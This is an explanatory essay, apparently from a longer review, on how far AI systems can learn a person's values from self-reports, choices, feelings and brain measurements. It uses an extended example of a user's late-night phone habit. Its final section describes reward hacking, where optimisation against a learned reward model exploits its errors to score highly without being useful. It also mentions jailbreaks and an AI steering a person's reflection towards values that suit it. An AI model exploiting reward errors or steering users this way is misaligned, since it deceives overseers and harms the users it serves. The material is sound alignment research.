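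This is a good defence of the shoppers' honesty, but it doesn't help an AI much. The order still changed what people chose, and an AI could not have learned from their reports that rearranging the table might change their choices. Some commentators on the review agreed that nobody had demonstrated a clever unconscious mind, but warned against concluding that unconscious influences don't exist. Shanks and Newell's reply, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, says that many other commentators added support for their position.

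Newell and Shanks also describe work in which people knew more than a direct question revealed. When 13 stockbrokers rated how much each kind of information mattered to their choice of stocks, their ratings correlated at only 0.34 with the weights their choices implied. But in another study, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at charts of 12 doctors' decision policies, including their own. When asked to pick the three closest to their own policy, they included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People may recognise their own way of deciding more easily than they can describe it.

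The most thorough test so far is by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. A table described each home by nine features, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices, using a model whose simplest version is

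value of a home = Σ weight × feature

Suppose a person choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20. A home that scores 0.8 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64 to them. A home that scores 0.3 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen is worth 0.225 + 0.18 = 0.405, so they should take the larger home. If they said that the kitchen mattered most, they would be misreporting their own weights. Many people used shortcuts, such as considering only one feature, so the researchers also fitted models of those shortcuts.

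The weights people said they gave to features matched the weights fitted to their choices well. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 when people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and they guessed 0.44 on average. Around half of the people choosing homes used a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded.

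Other people, offered a bonus for accuracy, then tried to work out the weights from the same choices. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know their own minds only as an outsider would. It doesn't quite prove that people observe their own thinking, since they may also remember past choices or know things about themselves that the observers didn't.

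The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues told people to pay attention to how they chose, then asked about features that everyone could see in a table. The shoppers had no reason to think about position. People seem to know fairly well how they weighed the things they consciously considered, but much less about what else influenced them. Maya has no table listing "videos", "time alone" and "relief from worry" as features of her evenings, so she may be less able to report how much each one influences her.

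Accuracy also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate. The assistant therefore can't judge whether to trust Maya's explanations by asking her how well she knows herself. It could ask for her priorities in an ordinary choice, such as which film to watch, and compare them with what she picks, but the result would be only a rough guide to how well she understands her nights.

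### What people know about their feelings and values

Some of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is about feelings. In one experiment they review, people with a fear of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up for slides that came before an electric shock, but never for slides of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others did, but they reported no less fear. The experiment doesn't show whether they failed to notice that their fear had faded or were just as afraid but a little braver.

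In another study, people wrote essays against their own opinions and moved towards the view they had defended. They could report their new opinion, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave the new opinion instead of the old one. If this holds for feelings, the assistant should ask Maya how she feels on the night itself and keep a record, because she may not notice a gradual change.

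Philosophers also disagree about how people know what they value. *How we know our own minds* (Carruthers, 2009) argues that people can directly observe their sensations and mental images, but learn their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others. On this view, Maya can notice a sinking feeling at midnight, but has to infer that she values sleep. Wentworth and Lorell likewise treat people's views about their own values as beliefs that could be mistaken. Such inferences can still be reliable, and Maya has far more evidence about herself than anyone else has.

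Jonathan Haidt and colleagues found in 2000 that people can be certain of a moral judgement without being able to justify it. They interviewed 30 students about a story in which a brother and sister sleep together once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and come to no harm. About a fifth found this acceptable. The interviewer challenged each reason the others gave, for example by pointing out that no child could result. Many ran out of reasons but still insisted that it was wrong. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding.

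Edward Royzman and colleagues objected in 2015 that many people don't believe the assurance that nobody was harmed. If so, they have a reason for their judgement, but the interviewer refused to accept it. Cillian McHugh and colleagues have since reproduced the effect, though how often it appears depends on what researchers count as dumbfounding. Even if Haidt is right, the students knew what they condemned but couldn't say where the judgement came from.

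Not knowing what caused a choice is weak evidence that someone doesn't know their own values. Newell and Shanks give the example of someone who orders spinach because it is healthy, having forgotten that their mother told them so as a child. Forgetting this doesn't make them wrong about wanting to be healthy. Likewise, a parent doesn't need to understand hormones to know that they love their child.

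Not knowing a cause matters more when people value something as a means. Suppose the videos are worth 1 to Maya in themselves, the lost sleep is worth −4, and relief from a worry is worth 5. If she hasn't noticed that scrolling relieves the worry, she will rate the habit at 1 − 4 = −3 and ask the assistant to stop it. With the relief included, the habit is worth 1 − 4 + 5 = 2 to her. She is right to value both sleep and peace of mind, but she is mistaken about whether an evening with or without scrolling gives her more of what she values. An assistant that relied on her report would make her life worse, and so would one that concluded from her mistake that she doesn't care about sleep.

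The strongest evidence that people can be wrong about their values themselves comes from another swapping trick. In a study published in 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a survey of moral opinions and secretly reversed two statements they had just rated. When people read their answers aloud and explained them, 69% failed to detect at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Grassi and colleagues' objection applies here too, because some of these people may have noticed the reversals and gone along with them. The survey also covered political questions that many people had probably thought little about. The study is a good reason to distrust a single survey answer about values, but it is much weaker evidence that Maya could be mistaken about loving a daughter.

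### The brain's hidden reward rule

People find it harder to report on the brain's reward system than on a choice between homes. They feel what the system produces, such as pleasure, hunger or shame, but can't observe the rule that produces these feelings. Nisbett and Wilson quote the psychologist George Mandler, who listed the brain's emotional evaluations among the processes that never become conscious and thought that people are aware only of the results. They add that Mandler had no direct evidence for this. His claim is still very plausible for basic drives, since nobody can feel a hormone's level and report how much weight it had.

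Sotala draws on a theory in which emotions come from automatic evaluations. Losing a first love and losing a treasured possession have little in common physically, but both can cause sadness because the brain classes each as the loss of something valued. The person feels the sadness without deciding to class the events together. A learner can benefit from such a rule without seeing it. Sotala cites an experiment in which a simulated agent with simple built-in evaluations learned faster than one rewarded only on reaching its goal, because the evaluations gave it continual feedback on how well it was doing.

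Byrnes's sketch of sympathy shows why a feeling reveals little about the rule that produces it. In its formula, a stranger's severe pain gives a reward of only −0.4 because the stranger's importance is set at 0.1. A close friend's slight discomfort, with an importance of 1, could also give −0.4. Someone who felt equally bad in both cases would know who was suffering but could not feel that their brain had divided the stranger's pain by ten, so they might sincerely say that they care about everyone equally.

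People can partly work out such rules by noticing patterns, such as quarrelling more before lunch. But a careful observer could notice the same pattern, and one with a blood test might explain it better. People may therefore not have the advantage here that they had over observers in Morris and colleagues' experiments. An AI that only has to serve Maya can learn a great deal from what she feels, but a developer who wants to copy the rule itself would need experiments on the brain, because interviews can't reveal it.

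### Forecasting choices from brain activity

Brain scans sometimes pick up information that people's reports miss. In 2012, Gregory Berns and Sara Moore published scans of 27 teenagers who had listened to songs by little-known artists. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, predicted the songs' sales over the following three years, while the teenagers' own ratings didn't. The correlation was about 0.3, which means the activity accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in sales. Berns and Moore had made the scans for another purpose and only later thought of comparing them with sales, so the result needed confirmation from studies designed to test it.

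In 2017, Alexander Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Brian Knutson scanned 30 people who were deciding whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in one brain region helped forecast which projects would reach their targets weeks later, while the participants' own decisions and ratings did not. Emily Falk and colleagues had found something similar in 2012 with about 30 smokers and three television campaigns for a helpline. Ranking the campaigns by activity in a region at the front of the brain gave the same order as ranking them by how much they increased calls, while the smokers' opinions did not. But with only three campaigns, a random ranking would be right one time in six.

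All three studies forecast what crowds would do, not what one person values. Knutson explains the results by proposing that the brain's early emotional response varies less from person to person than the deliberation that follows, so it generalises better to a market. If so, the scans predict crowd behaviour partly because they leave out what is particular to each person, which is what Maya's assistant most needs to know.

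The forecasts were also about buying, donating and calling, and nobody checked whether the buyers were glad afterwards. Much of the activity in the nucleus accumbens relates to wanting, so a scan of Maya at midnight would probably predict that she will watch another video, which thirty nights of records already predict. Brain measurements can add to what people say about their choices without revealing any more about what they would approve of.

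### What each approach loses and keeps

If people are poor at explaining themselves, teaching AI values in words suffers most. Bell and colleagues build principles from the reasons annotators write down, and some of those reasons will be guesses or made up to be polite. Developers could check a reason by testing whether it predicts the same person's later choices, since a real priority should carry over to new cases. Other parts of the approach need less self-knowledge. Klingefjord and colleagues ask which of two values is wiser in a situation, and people can judge that without knowing what caused their own past behaviour. Writing also contains many descriptions of other people's motives, which authors could write without examining their own.

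Maya can probably say how she feels at midnight even if she can't say why, so researchers who learn from feelings still have their main source of evidence. But she can't help them find out what the feeling is about. Sotala's AI was always meant to discover many of a person's rewards for itself. It could do this by changing one thing at a time, for example by giving Maya an hour alone without the phone and asking how she felt.

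Learning from choices is appealing largely because it requires no introspection, but a method that does this will also learn from influences that the chooser never noticed. If one of two identical pairs of stockings had always lain on the right and been chosen four times as often as the other, the Bradley–Terry formula would rate it about 1.4 points higher, since exp(1.4) is about 4. Researchers can remove this error by shuffling the order, but only because they already know about the effect of position, which the shoppers would never have reported.

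A hand-written reward based on a sleep sensor also works without Maya's explanations. But Silver and Sutton want the user's satisfaction to adjust the reward, and satisfaction depends partly on what people believe has helped them. If Maya sleeps better because the weather has cooled, she may credit the assistant's new lighting, just as the students blamed the power saw. The network would then increase the reward for lighting that had no effect.

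Copying the brain's social drives depends least on what users can report, because the rule would come from neuroscience. But Byrnes relies on introspection for parts of his theory, such as his account of pride, and those parts need independent evidence. Developers would also have to find out whether people liked how the finished AI treated them. Maya could probably tell them that without knowing why she picks up her phone.

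## Whether choices and feelings settle what a person values

Suppose Maya's assistant could predict what she would do in any situation. It might know that she scrolls until 1 a.m. when her phone is charged and goes to bed at 11 p.m. when it isn't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour is not enough to determine what they value.

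### Three explanations of the same night

Armstrong and Mindermann split any explanation of behaviour into two parts. The reward function gives what the person wants, and the planner is the rule that turns those wants into actions, including all the person's skills, habits and mistakes. An explanation fits if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces the observed behaviour. At least three very different explanations always fit. If Maya has only two options each night, they look like this:

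| Explanation | Worth of videos | Worth of sleep | Maya's planner | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the better option | More videos |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the worse option | More sleep |
| Pure habit | 0 | 0 | Picks videos whatever they are worth | Nothing, since she wants nothing |

All three explanations predict that Maya will watch videos every night. Watching her in other situations doesn't help, because an observer can extend each explanation to cover them. The rational version gives a reward of 1 to whatever Maya would do in each situation and 0 to everything else, so it rewards sleep on nights when her phone is dead. The anti-rational version reverses the signs of these rewards. Any reward function will fit if the observer pairs it with a planner that ignores the reward, so Maya might care only about learning Portuguese and never act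 on it.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward from behaviour, avoids this by assuming people choose well or nearly well. If the man in the park always chose the best route, an observer could learn a lot about his reward by watching him in enough different places. Without an assumption about his planner, the observer could not work out his reward from any number of places.

An assistant that makes no such assumption can't limit the damage very well either. Suppose each option is worth between −1 and 1 to Maya. The worst mistake is to give her an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a loss of 2. If the assistant chooses by tossing a coin, its expected loss is never more than 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that no strategy can guarantee an expected loss lower than half of the worst possible loss, which the coin already achieves.

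### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

An anti-rational Maya sounds absurd. Scientists often reject absurd explanations in favor of simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function.

An example with invented lengths shows why this fails. Suppose the shortest program for Maya's behaviour takes 1,000 bits. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour. Each explanation in the table adds only a short instruction to that program, such as "reward whatever she does", so it might take 1,010 bits. A realistic explanation, which describes her tiredness, her habits and what she cares about, might take 1,200. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the realistic one starts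 out 2¹⁹⁰ times less likely than any of the absurd ones in the table.

The realistic explanation also has a mirror image, in which all her values are reversed and she skilfully pursues what she least wants. This version takes only a few more bits to describe, so favouring simpler explanations barely helps to choose between the two. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that data can never change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. This does no harm in physics, because an engineer can use either theory. But an assistant has to use its theory of Maya to decide how to act as well as to predict what she will do, and the two explanations call for opposite actions.

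Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible in any reasonable programming language, but they only argue, without proof, that the realistic one is longer. A realistic planner would have to include the size of every human bias. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, since people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes.

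### Deciding what counts as a mistake

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An AI would need some of these assumptions too, and a model trained on human writing would probably learn the common ones. It would then be no more likely than Maya's friends to think that she ruins her evenings on purpose.

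But her friends might still disagree about whether she prefers sleep and gives in to temptation, or prefers the videos and feels she ought to be sorry. Shared assumptions don't always settle such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

One way to get more evidence is to look at how a person decides. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident play that his hand is better. The two rewards are opposites, but they lead to the same call. An observer could tell which she wanted if they could see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. To do this with a real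 person, researchers would have to know which brain activity represents the cards.

Armstrong built a research agenda on this idea and discussed it in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He assumes that people's preferences are in the small mental models they use to judge one outcome better than another. For example, someone planning a trip to the cinema may imagine that it would be better with a friend, without thinking about the rest of the world. An AI would collect many of these partial preferences, remove those that depend on factual errors, and combine the rest into one utility function. People's preferences about their own preferences could change how much each one counts.

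Suppose Maya's midnight thought that another video would be nice has a weight of 5, and her breakfast wish for more sleep has a weight of 4. The total favours the videos by 1. If she also wants to be less ruled by her phone, and this halves the weight of the midnight thought, the total favours sleep by 1.5. The result depends on how much the AI lets that wish reduce the weight. Armstrong accepts that his method involves many such choices, and aims for an adequate result that would not become disastrous if someone made the choices a little differently. That is a sensible aim for a powerful AI, but it could leave open whether Maya should watch another video or go to sleep.

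Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, instead build known human errors into the planner. One is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and d in days, $110 tomorrow feels like 110/2 = $55, so the person takes $100 today. If both payments are 30 days later, the $110 feels like 110/32 = $3.44 and the $100 like 100/31 = $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum.

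Maya could be making the same error. Suppose the videos are worth 4 to her at midnight, a good night's sleep is worth 10 at eight the next morning, and k is 0.5 per hour.

| When she considers it | Videos | Sleep | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 4 / (1 + 0.5 × 12) = 0.57 | 10 / (1 + 0.5 × 20) = 0.91 | Sleep |
| Midnight | 4 | 10 / (1 + 0.5 × 8) = 2 | Videos |

She would plan an early night every day but scroll through videos every night, even though she valued sleep two and a half times as much as the videos. Under the noisy-choice model, thirty nights of scrolling could never lead to the conclusion that she values sleep more.

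An AI can look for signs of temptation in what people do in advance to avoid it. In one test by Evans and colleagues, a simulated person went out to eat three times. Twice the person ended up at a doughnut shop, and once they took a long way round to a vegetarian café, apparently to avoid passing the doughnuts. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people who saw the same trips thought so too. Both figures are close to 50%, so the test supports the model only weakly, but it shows how a model can infer that someone prefers the option they chose less often. Maya might leave similar evidence by charging her phone in the kitchen.

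Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted values as a person's real preferences and the pull of a nearby pleasure as a bias. Most people would agree about a smoker who wants to quit. But someone could argue that Maya's midnight preference is the real one, and that at noon she fails to appreciate how good the videos will be.

Economists make a similar choice when they measure the problem. In 2022, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated from an experiment with about 2,000 Americans that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Their model treats people's long-run preferences as the standard, so use caused by temptation counts as a mistake. A different standard would give a different percentage from the same data.

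De Font-Reaulx hopes to learn more from the links between values. An AI can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if nobody has seen that person react to one, because a scorpion threatens things almost everyone values, such as health. Similarly, if Maya cares about her health and her work and knows that both suffer when she is tired, an AI could infer that she values sleep even if she never goes to bed on time.

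This assumes that Miriam's values fit together rationally and that the AI knows what she believes. Even then, the AI can't rule out that all her values are reversed, because the same links would hold. She would then want the flu, dislike the vaccination because it prevents flu, and get vaccinated because she pursues what she dislikes. To rule this out, an AI still has to assume that people generally pursue what they value.

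De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do about false beliefs. His example is a person who values smoking only because they think it has almost no effect on their health. If Maya stayed up because she wrongly believed that five hours' sleep was enough, the assistant would have to choose between what she wants and what she would want if she knew it wasn't.

### Hidden context in people's comparisons

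Developers who train chatbots on people's comparisons also have to interpret choices without knowing everything that influenced them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data given to the reward model. This could be the rater's income, the day of the week, or whether the developers asked the rater to pick the more helpful answer or the more harmless one.

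Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 from the other content and nothing from information about the grant, while 20% gain 10 from the information and nothing from the other content. On average, the information is worth 2 per user and the other content 0.8. But users prefer the other content in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it higher and the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

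Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning a comparison against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each answer any score.

For Maya, the hidden context could be the time of day. At breakfast, she ranks an early night first, half an hour of videos second and scrolling until 1 a.m. last. At midnight, she ranks the half hour first, scrolling until 1 a.m. second and the early night last. If she makes 55% of her comparisons at breakfast, the options score as follows:

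| Option | Wins against early night | Wins against half an hour | Wins against scrolling until 1 a.m. | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early night | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Half an hour of videos | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Scrolling until 1 a.m. | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The reward model would rank the half hour highest, although Maya prefers the early night in most direct comparisons between the two. If the developers had left scrolling until 1 a.m. off the list of options, the early night would have come first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as a tendency to rank compromises that no group strongly objects to above divisive answers. A compromise may be fine for Maya's bedtime, but it comes from the fitting method and the list of options, and she never agreed to either.

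Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tried this on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, and the ranges showed where the two conflicted. When answers with uncertain scores were marked down, the reward model was also much less likely to score harmful answers produced by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards) above safe ones. With Maya's comparisons, a wide range would be a sign that something was missing, but it wouldn't show what.

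Later work tries to supply the missing context. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of their choices. Such a model would help with the students, but it gives each type of person a single reward function, and Maya's ranking changes during the day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes changes in the rater's state as an alternative explanation of their choices. An assistant that recorded the time of each comparison could learn both of Maya's rankings correctly, but it would still have to decide which one to follow.

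*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether such answers are preferences at all. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related, which suggests that many had no opinion to report. Others form a view on the spot that depends on how the question is worded. Raters may also answer consistently but interpret the question differently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

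In two collections of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency pushed the results in a particular direction instead of averaging out. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Developers should therefore check for inconsistency, but the result doesn't show that the remaining ratings are closer to people's values, because inconsistent raters may also have different values from the rest.

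### Wanting without liking

If choices are ambiguous, an AI might turn to feelings, but feelings don't always agree with each other. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge studies how wanting differs from liking in animals. When he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if nobody had fed them. But when sugar touched their tongues, they made the same facial expressions of pleasure as other rats.

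Raising dopamine, by contrast, increased wanting. In 2003, Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues tested mice with a mutation that raised the dopamine between their brain cells by about 70%. These mice ran to a sweet reward more directly than normal mice and were harder to distract, but their faces showed no more pleasure when they tasted it.

The evidence in people is less clear. Sebastian Korb and colleagues (2020) gave 131 volunteers a drug that blocks dopamine, a drug that blocks the brain's natural opioids, or a placebo. Both drugs reduced the effort people made to get food, but only the opioid blocker reduced their positive facial expressions when they received something they liked. This fits Berridge's theory, but neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards. Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) also found that a drug that raises dopamine increased the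 pleasure 27 people took in music, while one that blocks dopamine reduced it. Wanting and liking therefore seem to be separable in people, but probably less cleanly than in rats. Even so, Maya's strong urge to use the phone is poor evidence that she enjoys it.

### Remembered and predicted feelings

An AI that relied on liking would also have to choose between the pleasure someone feels at the time and the pleasure they remember. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (1993) showed that the two can differ. In one trial, 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Given a choice of which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the longer one.

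To explain this, the researchers proposed that people judge a past experience mostly by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 throughout the first minute and then falls to 7, 6 and 5 over the next three ten-second periods. If we add up the pain scores for each ten-second period, the short trial totals 6 × 8 = 48 and the long one totals 48 + 18 = 66. But the average of the worst and last moments is 8 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one.

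Thirty-two students is a small sample, but later studies support the main finding. Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly divided 682 patients having a colonoscopy into two groups. For one group, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the unpleasantness of the whole procedure at 4.4 out of 10, and the other group rated it at 4.9. In a meta-analysis, Balca Alaybek and colleagues (2022) found that the average of people's feelings at the most intense moment and at the end correlated at about 0.58 with their overall ratings, while duration had little effect. However, their average feeling across the whole experience predicted the ratings about equally well. So the evidence that people neglect duration is stronger than the evidence that they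 give special weight to the most intense moment and the end.

The students may not have made a mistake. They may have cared about having a better memory of the experience, or preferred things to end well. But an assistant that aimed for good memories could make a dull evening longer if it also added something pleasant at the end, while one that aimed for good feelings at the time would have no reason to do that.

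People also misjudge how they will feel. Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert (2003) studied university students who were assigned to houses by lottery. The students expected to be much happier in the popular houses than in the unpopular ones, but a year later those in both kinds of house were about equally happy. Wilson and Gilbert use the term "impact bias" for this tendency to overestimate how much an event will affect one's feelings.

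Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that the questions had exaggerated the bias. Researchers often asked people how they would feel about an event, but later asked how they felt in general. When Levine and colleagues made sure that people understood both questions to be about the event, the forecasts were much more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the bias also appears in studies without this flaw. The size of the bias is still in dispute, but forecasts do give some indication of later feelings. Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed earlier studies in 2012 and found an average correlation of 0.28 between how people expected to feel and how they later felt.

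A correlation of 0.28 means that forecasts account for about 8% of the differences between people's later feelings. If Maya says she would hate an evening without her phone, the assistant should take that seriously as a reason not to force one on her, but not as a reliable prediction of how she would feel. She could test the prediction by trying it once.

### Which signal should count

Sotala would give most weight to liking, because things people both want and enjoy seem closer to what matters to them, while wanting without enjoyment is closer to a compulsion. This fits Maya's scrolling well, but it works less well for someone who sits all night with a dying parent, which is painful but may matter to them more than anything they enjoy that year.

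An AI could instead look for whatever the brain treats as rewarding, an approach the philosopher Patrick Butlin considered in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021). He defines a person's reward function as their inborn tendency to treat some things as good or bad when learning what to value. Food, injury and some kinds of social contact are probably part of it. People have to learn to value ice cream or a particular friendship, so those are not included. The reward function is fundamental in that the person's other values develop from it.

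Butlin tests any proposed target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person. A life high in human reward would include plenty of food, little illness and, if the brain only gives large social rewards for real relationships, good friends and family. It could lack knowledge and achievement, but some psychologists and computer scientists think that making progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, such a life would include some of these too.

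He also gives reasons for doubt. If reward is a signal inside the brain, a machine could produce a high-reward life by stimulating the right cells. If reward is pleasure, a life of pleasant simulated experiences would also score highly. Many philosophers think such a life would not be good, and cite Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked. People may not have a single reward function, since the brain seems to use several learning systems that could each have their own. Some researchers doubt that reward is a good model of human choice at all. The debunking argument that Dale and Saad apply to AI is another reason to doubt that evolved rewards deserve this authority.

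The remaining candidate is considered judgement, meaning what someone would endorse with accurate information and time to think. By this standard, sitting with a dying parent can be valuable, and people can reject their own cravings. But judgements depend on how the question is framed. Most people refuse to enter Nozick's machine, but when Felipe De Brigard told students in a 2010 study to imagine they were already in one, roughly half wanted to stay. Perhaps people who refuse to enter object partly to giving up the life they know, and not only to living one that isn't real.

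In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong objects that reflection has no natural stopping point near where the person began. Someone could keep revising their values until they were consistent and end up with values their earlier self would have hated. He prefers a result that stays close to the person's present values. The danger is greater if an AI chooses which arguments the person hears, because it could then steer them towards values that suit it.

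These standards would lead Maya's assistant to do different things:

| What the assistant goes by | What it would probably do |
|---|---|
| Her choices | Recommend more videos |
| Her enjoyment at the time | Replace the videos with something she enjoys more, even if it also keeps her up late |
| Her pleasant memories | Make sure the evening ends well, however long it lasts |
| Her brain's reward function | Look for rest, food, company and something new to learn |
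| Her considered judgement | Help her keep to the bedtime she endorses, and find her time alone earlier in the evening |

Better evidence would narrow these options. Maya might stop defending the videos if she found out that she barely enjoys them, or stop condemning them if she found out that they keep a serious worry away. But even complete knowledge of her brain would not show which standard to use. Someone who thinks a good life is a pleasant one will choose enjoyment, while someone who thinks adults should run their own lives will give more weight to Maya's choices or judgement, even when these make her less happy. This disagreement is partly ethical, and Butlin's test doesn't avoid it, because applying it requires an opinion about what makes a life good.

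The assistant could let Maya decide, which most people would probably consider fair, but her answer would again depend on when it asked her.

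## Whether a learned reward holds up when an AI optimises it

Maya's step count failed as a reward because the assistant could raise it without making her fitter. A reward model learned from her choices can include things no designer thought to write down, but it is still only an estimate of what she values. An assistant that searches for the plan with the highest estimate will tend to find plans that the model overrates, and a longer search will usually find worse overestimates. How serious this problem is depends on the kind of errors the model makes.

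### Why searching magnifies error

Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an error. In the simplest case, value and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

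Var is the variance, a measure of how widely something is spread. If value and error have equal variance, a plan that scores 3 has an expected true value of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. If the error's variance is four times the value's, the expected true value is only 3 × 1/5 = 0.6.

The winning plan is then worse than its score suggests, but a longer search still finds better plans. This changes if a few errors are enormous. Suppose the assistant scores some random plans for Maya's evening and picks the one with the highest score. In the right-hand column below, one plan in 1,000 also triggers an error in the reward model that adds anything from 100 to a million points to the plan's score.

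| Plans compared | Average true value of the winner, normal errors | The same, with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

A set of ten plans will rarely include one that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, but a set of ten thousand almost certainly will. The highest-scoring plan is then no better than one picked at random.

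RLHF usually penalises a chatbot for changing too much, which is meant to stop it from exploiting errors in the learned reward. Developers measure the change by KL divergence, which is 0 if the chatbot gives every answer with the same probability as before and grows as the probabilities change. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty may not be enough when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. The chatbot can then get as much average reward as you like, with almost no KL divergence, while being no more useful than before. For example, an answer that the reward model overrates by a million points adds 100 to the average even if the chatbot gives it only once in 10,000 times.

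If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and there is no upper limit on how useful the chatbot can be, loosening the penalty makes it more and more useful. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found that the models' scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about future reward models, and the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of true value.

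A reward model can also look accurate in ordinary use and still fail under a long search. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a chatbot has three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the chatbot gives it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A tester who looked at typical answers would mostly see A and B, which the reward model ranks correctly. If the chatbot writes four answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.84. If it writes 100, average quality falls to 0.47, because the 100 answers usually include C, which always gets the highest reward.

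Some errors in a learned reward do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks the answers perfectly. Errors matter when they favour behaviour that the AI can find during optimisation.

### How far optimisation helps before it hurts

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters. They used it to label which of two answers was better, trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised chatbots against the smaller models. They tracked how the large model's score changed during this optimisation, treating it as the true score.

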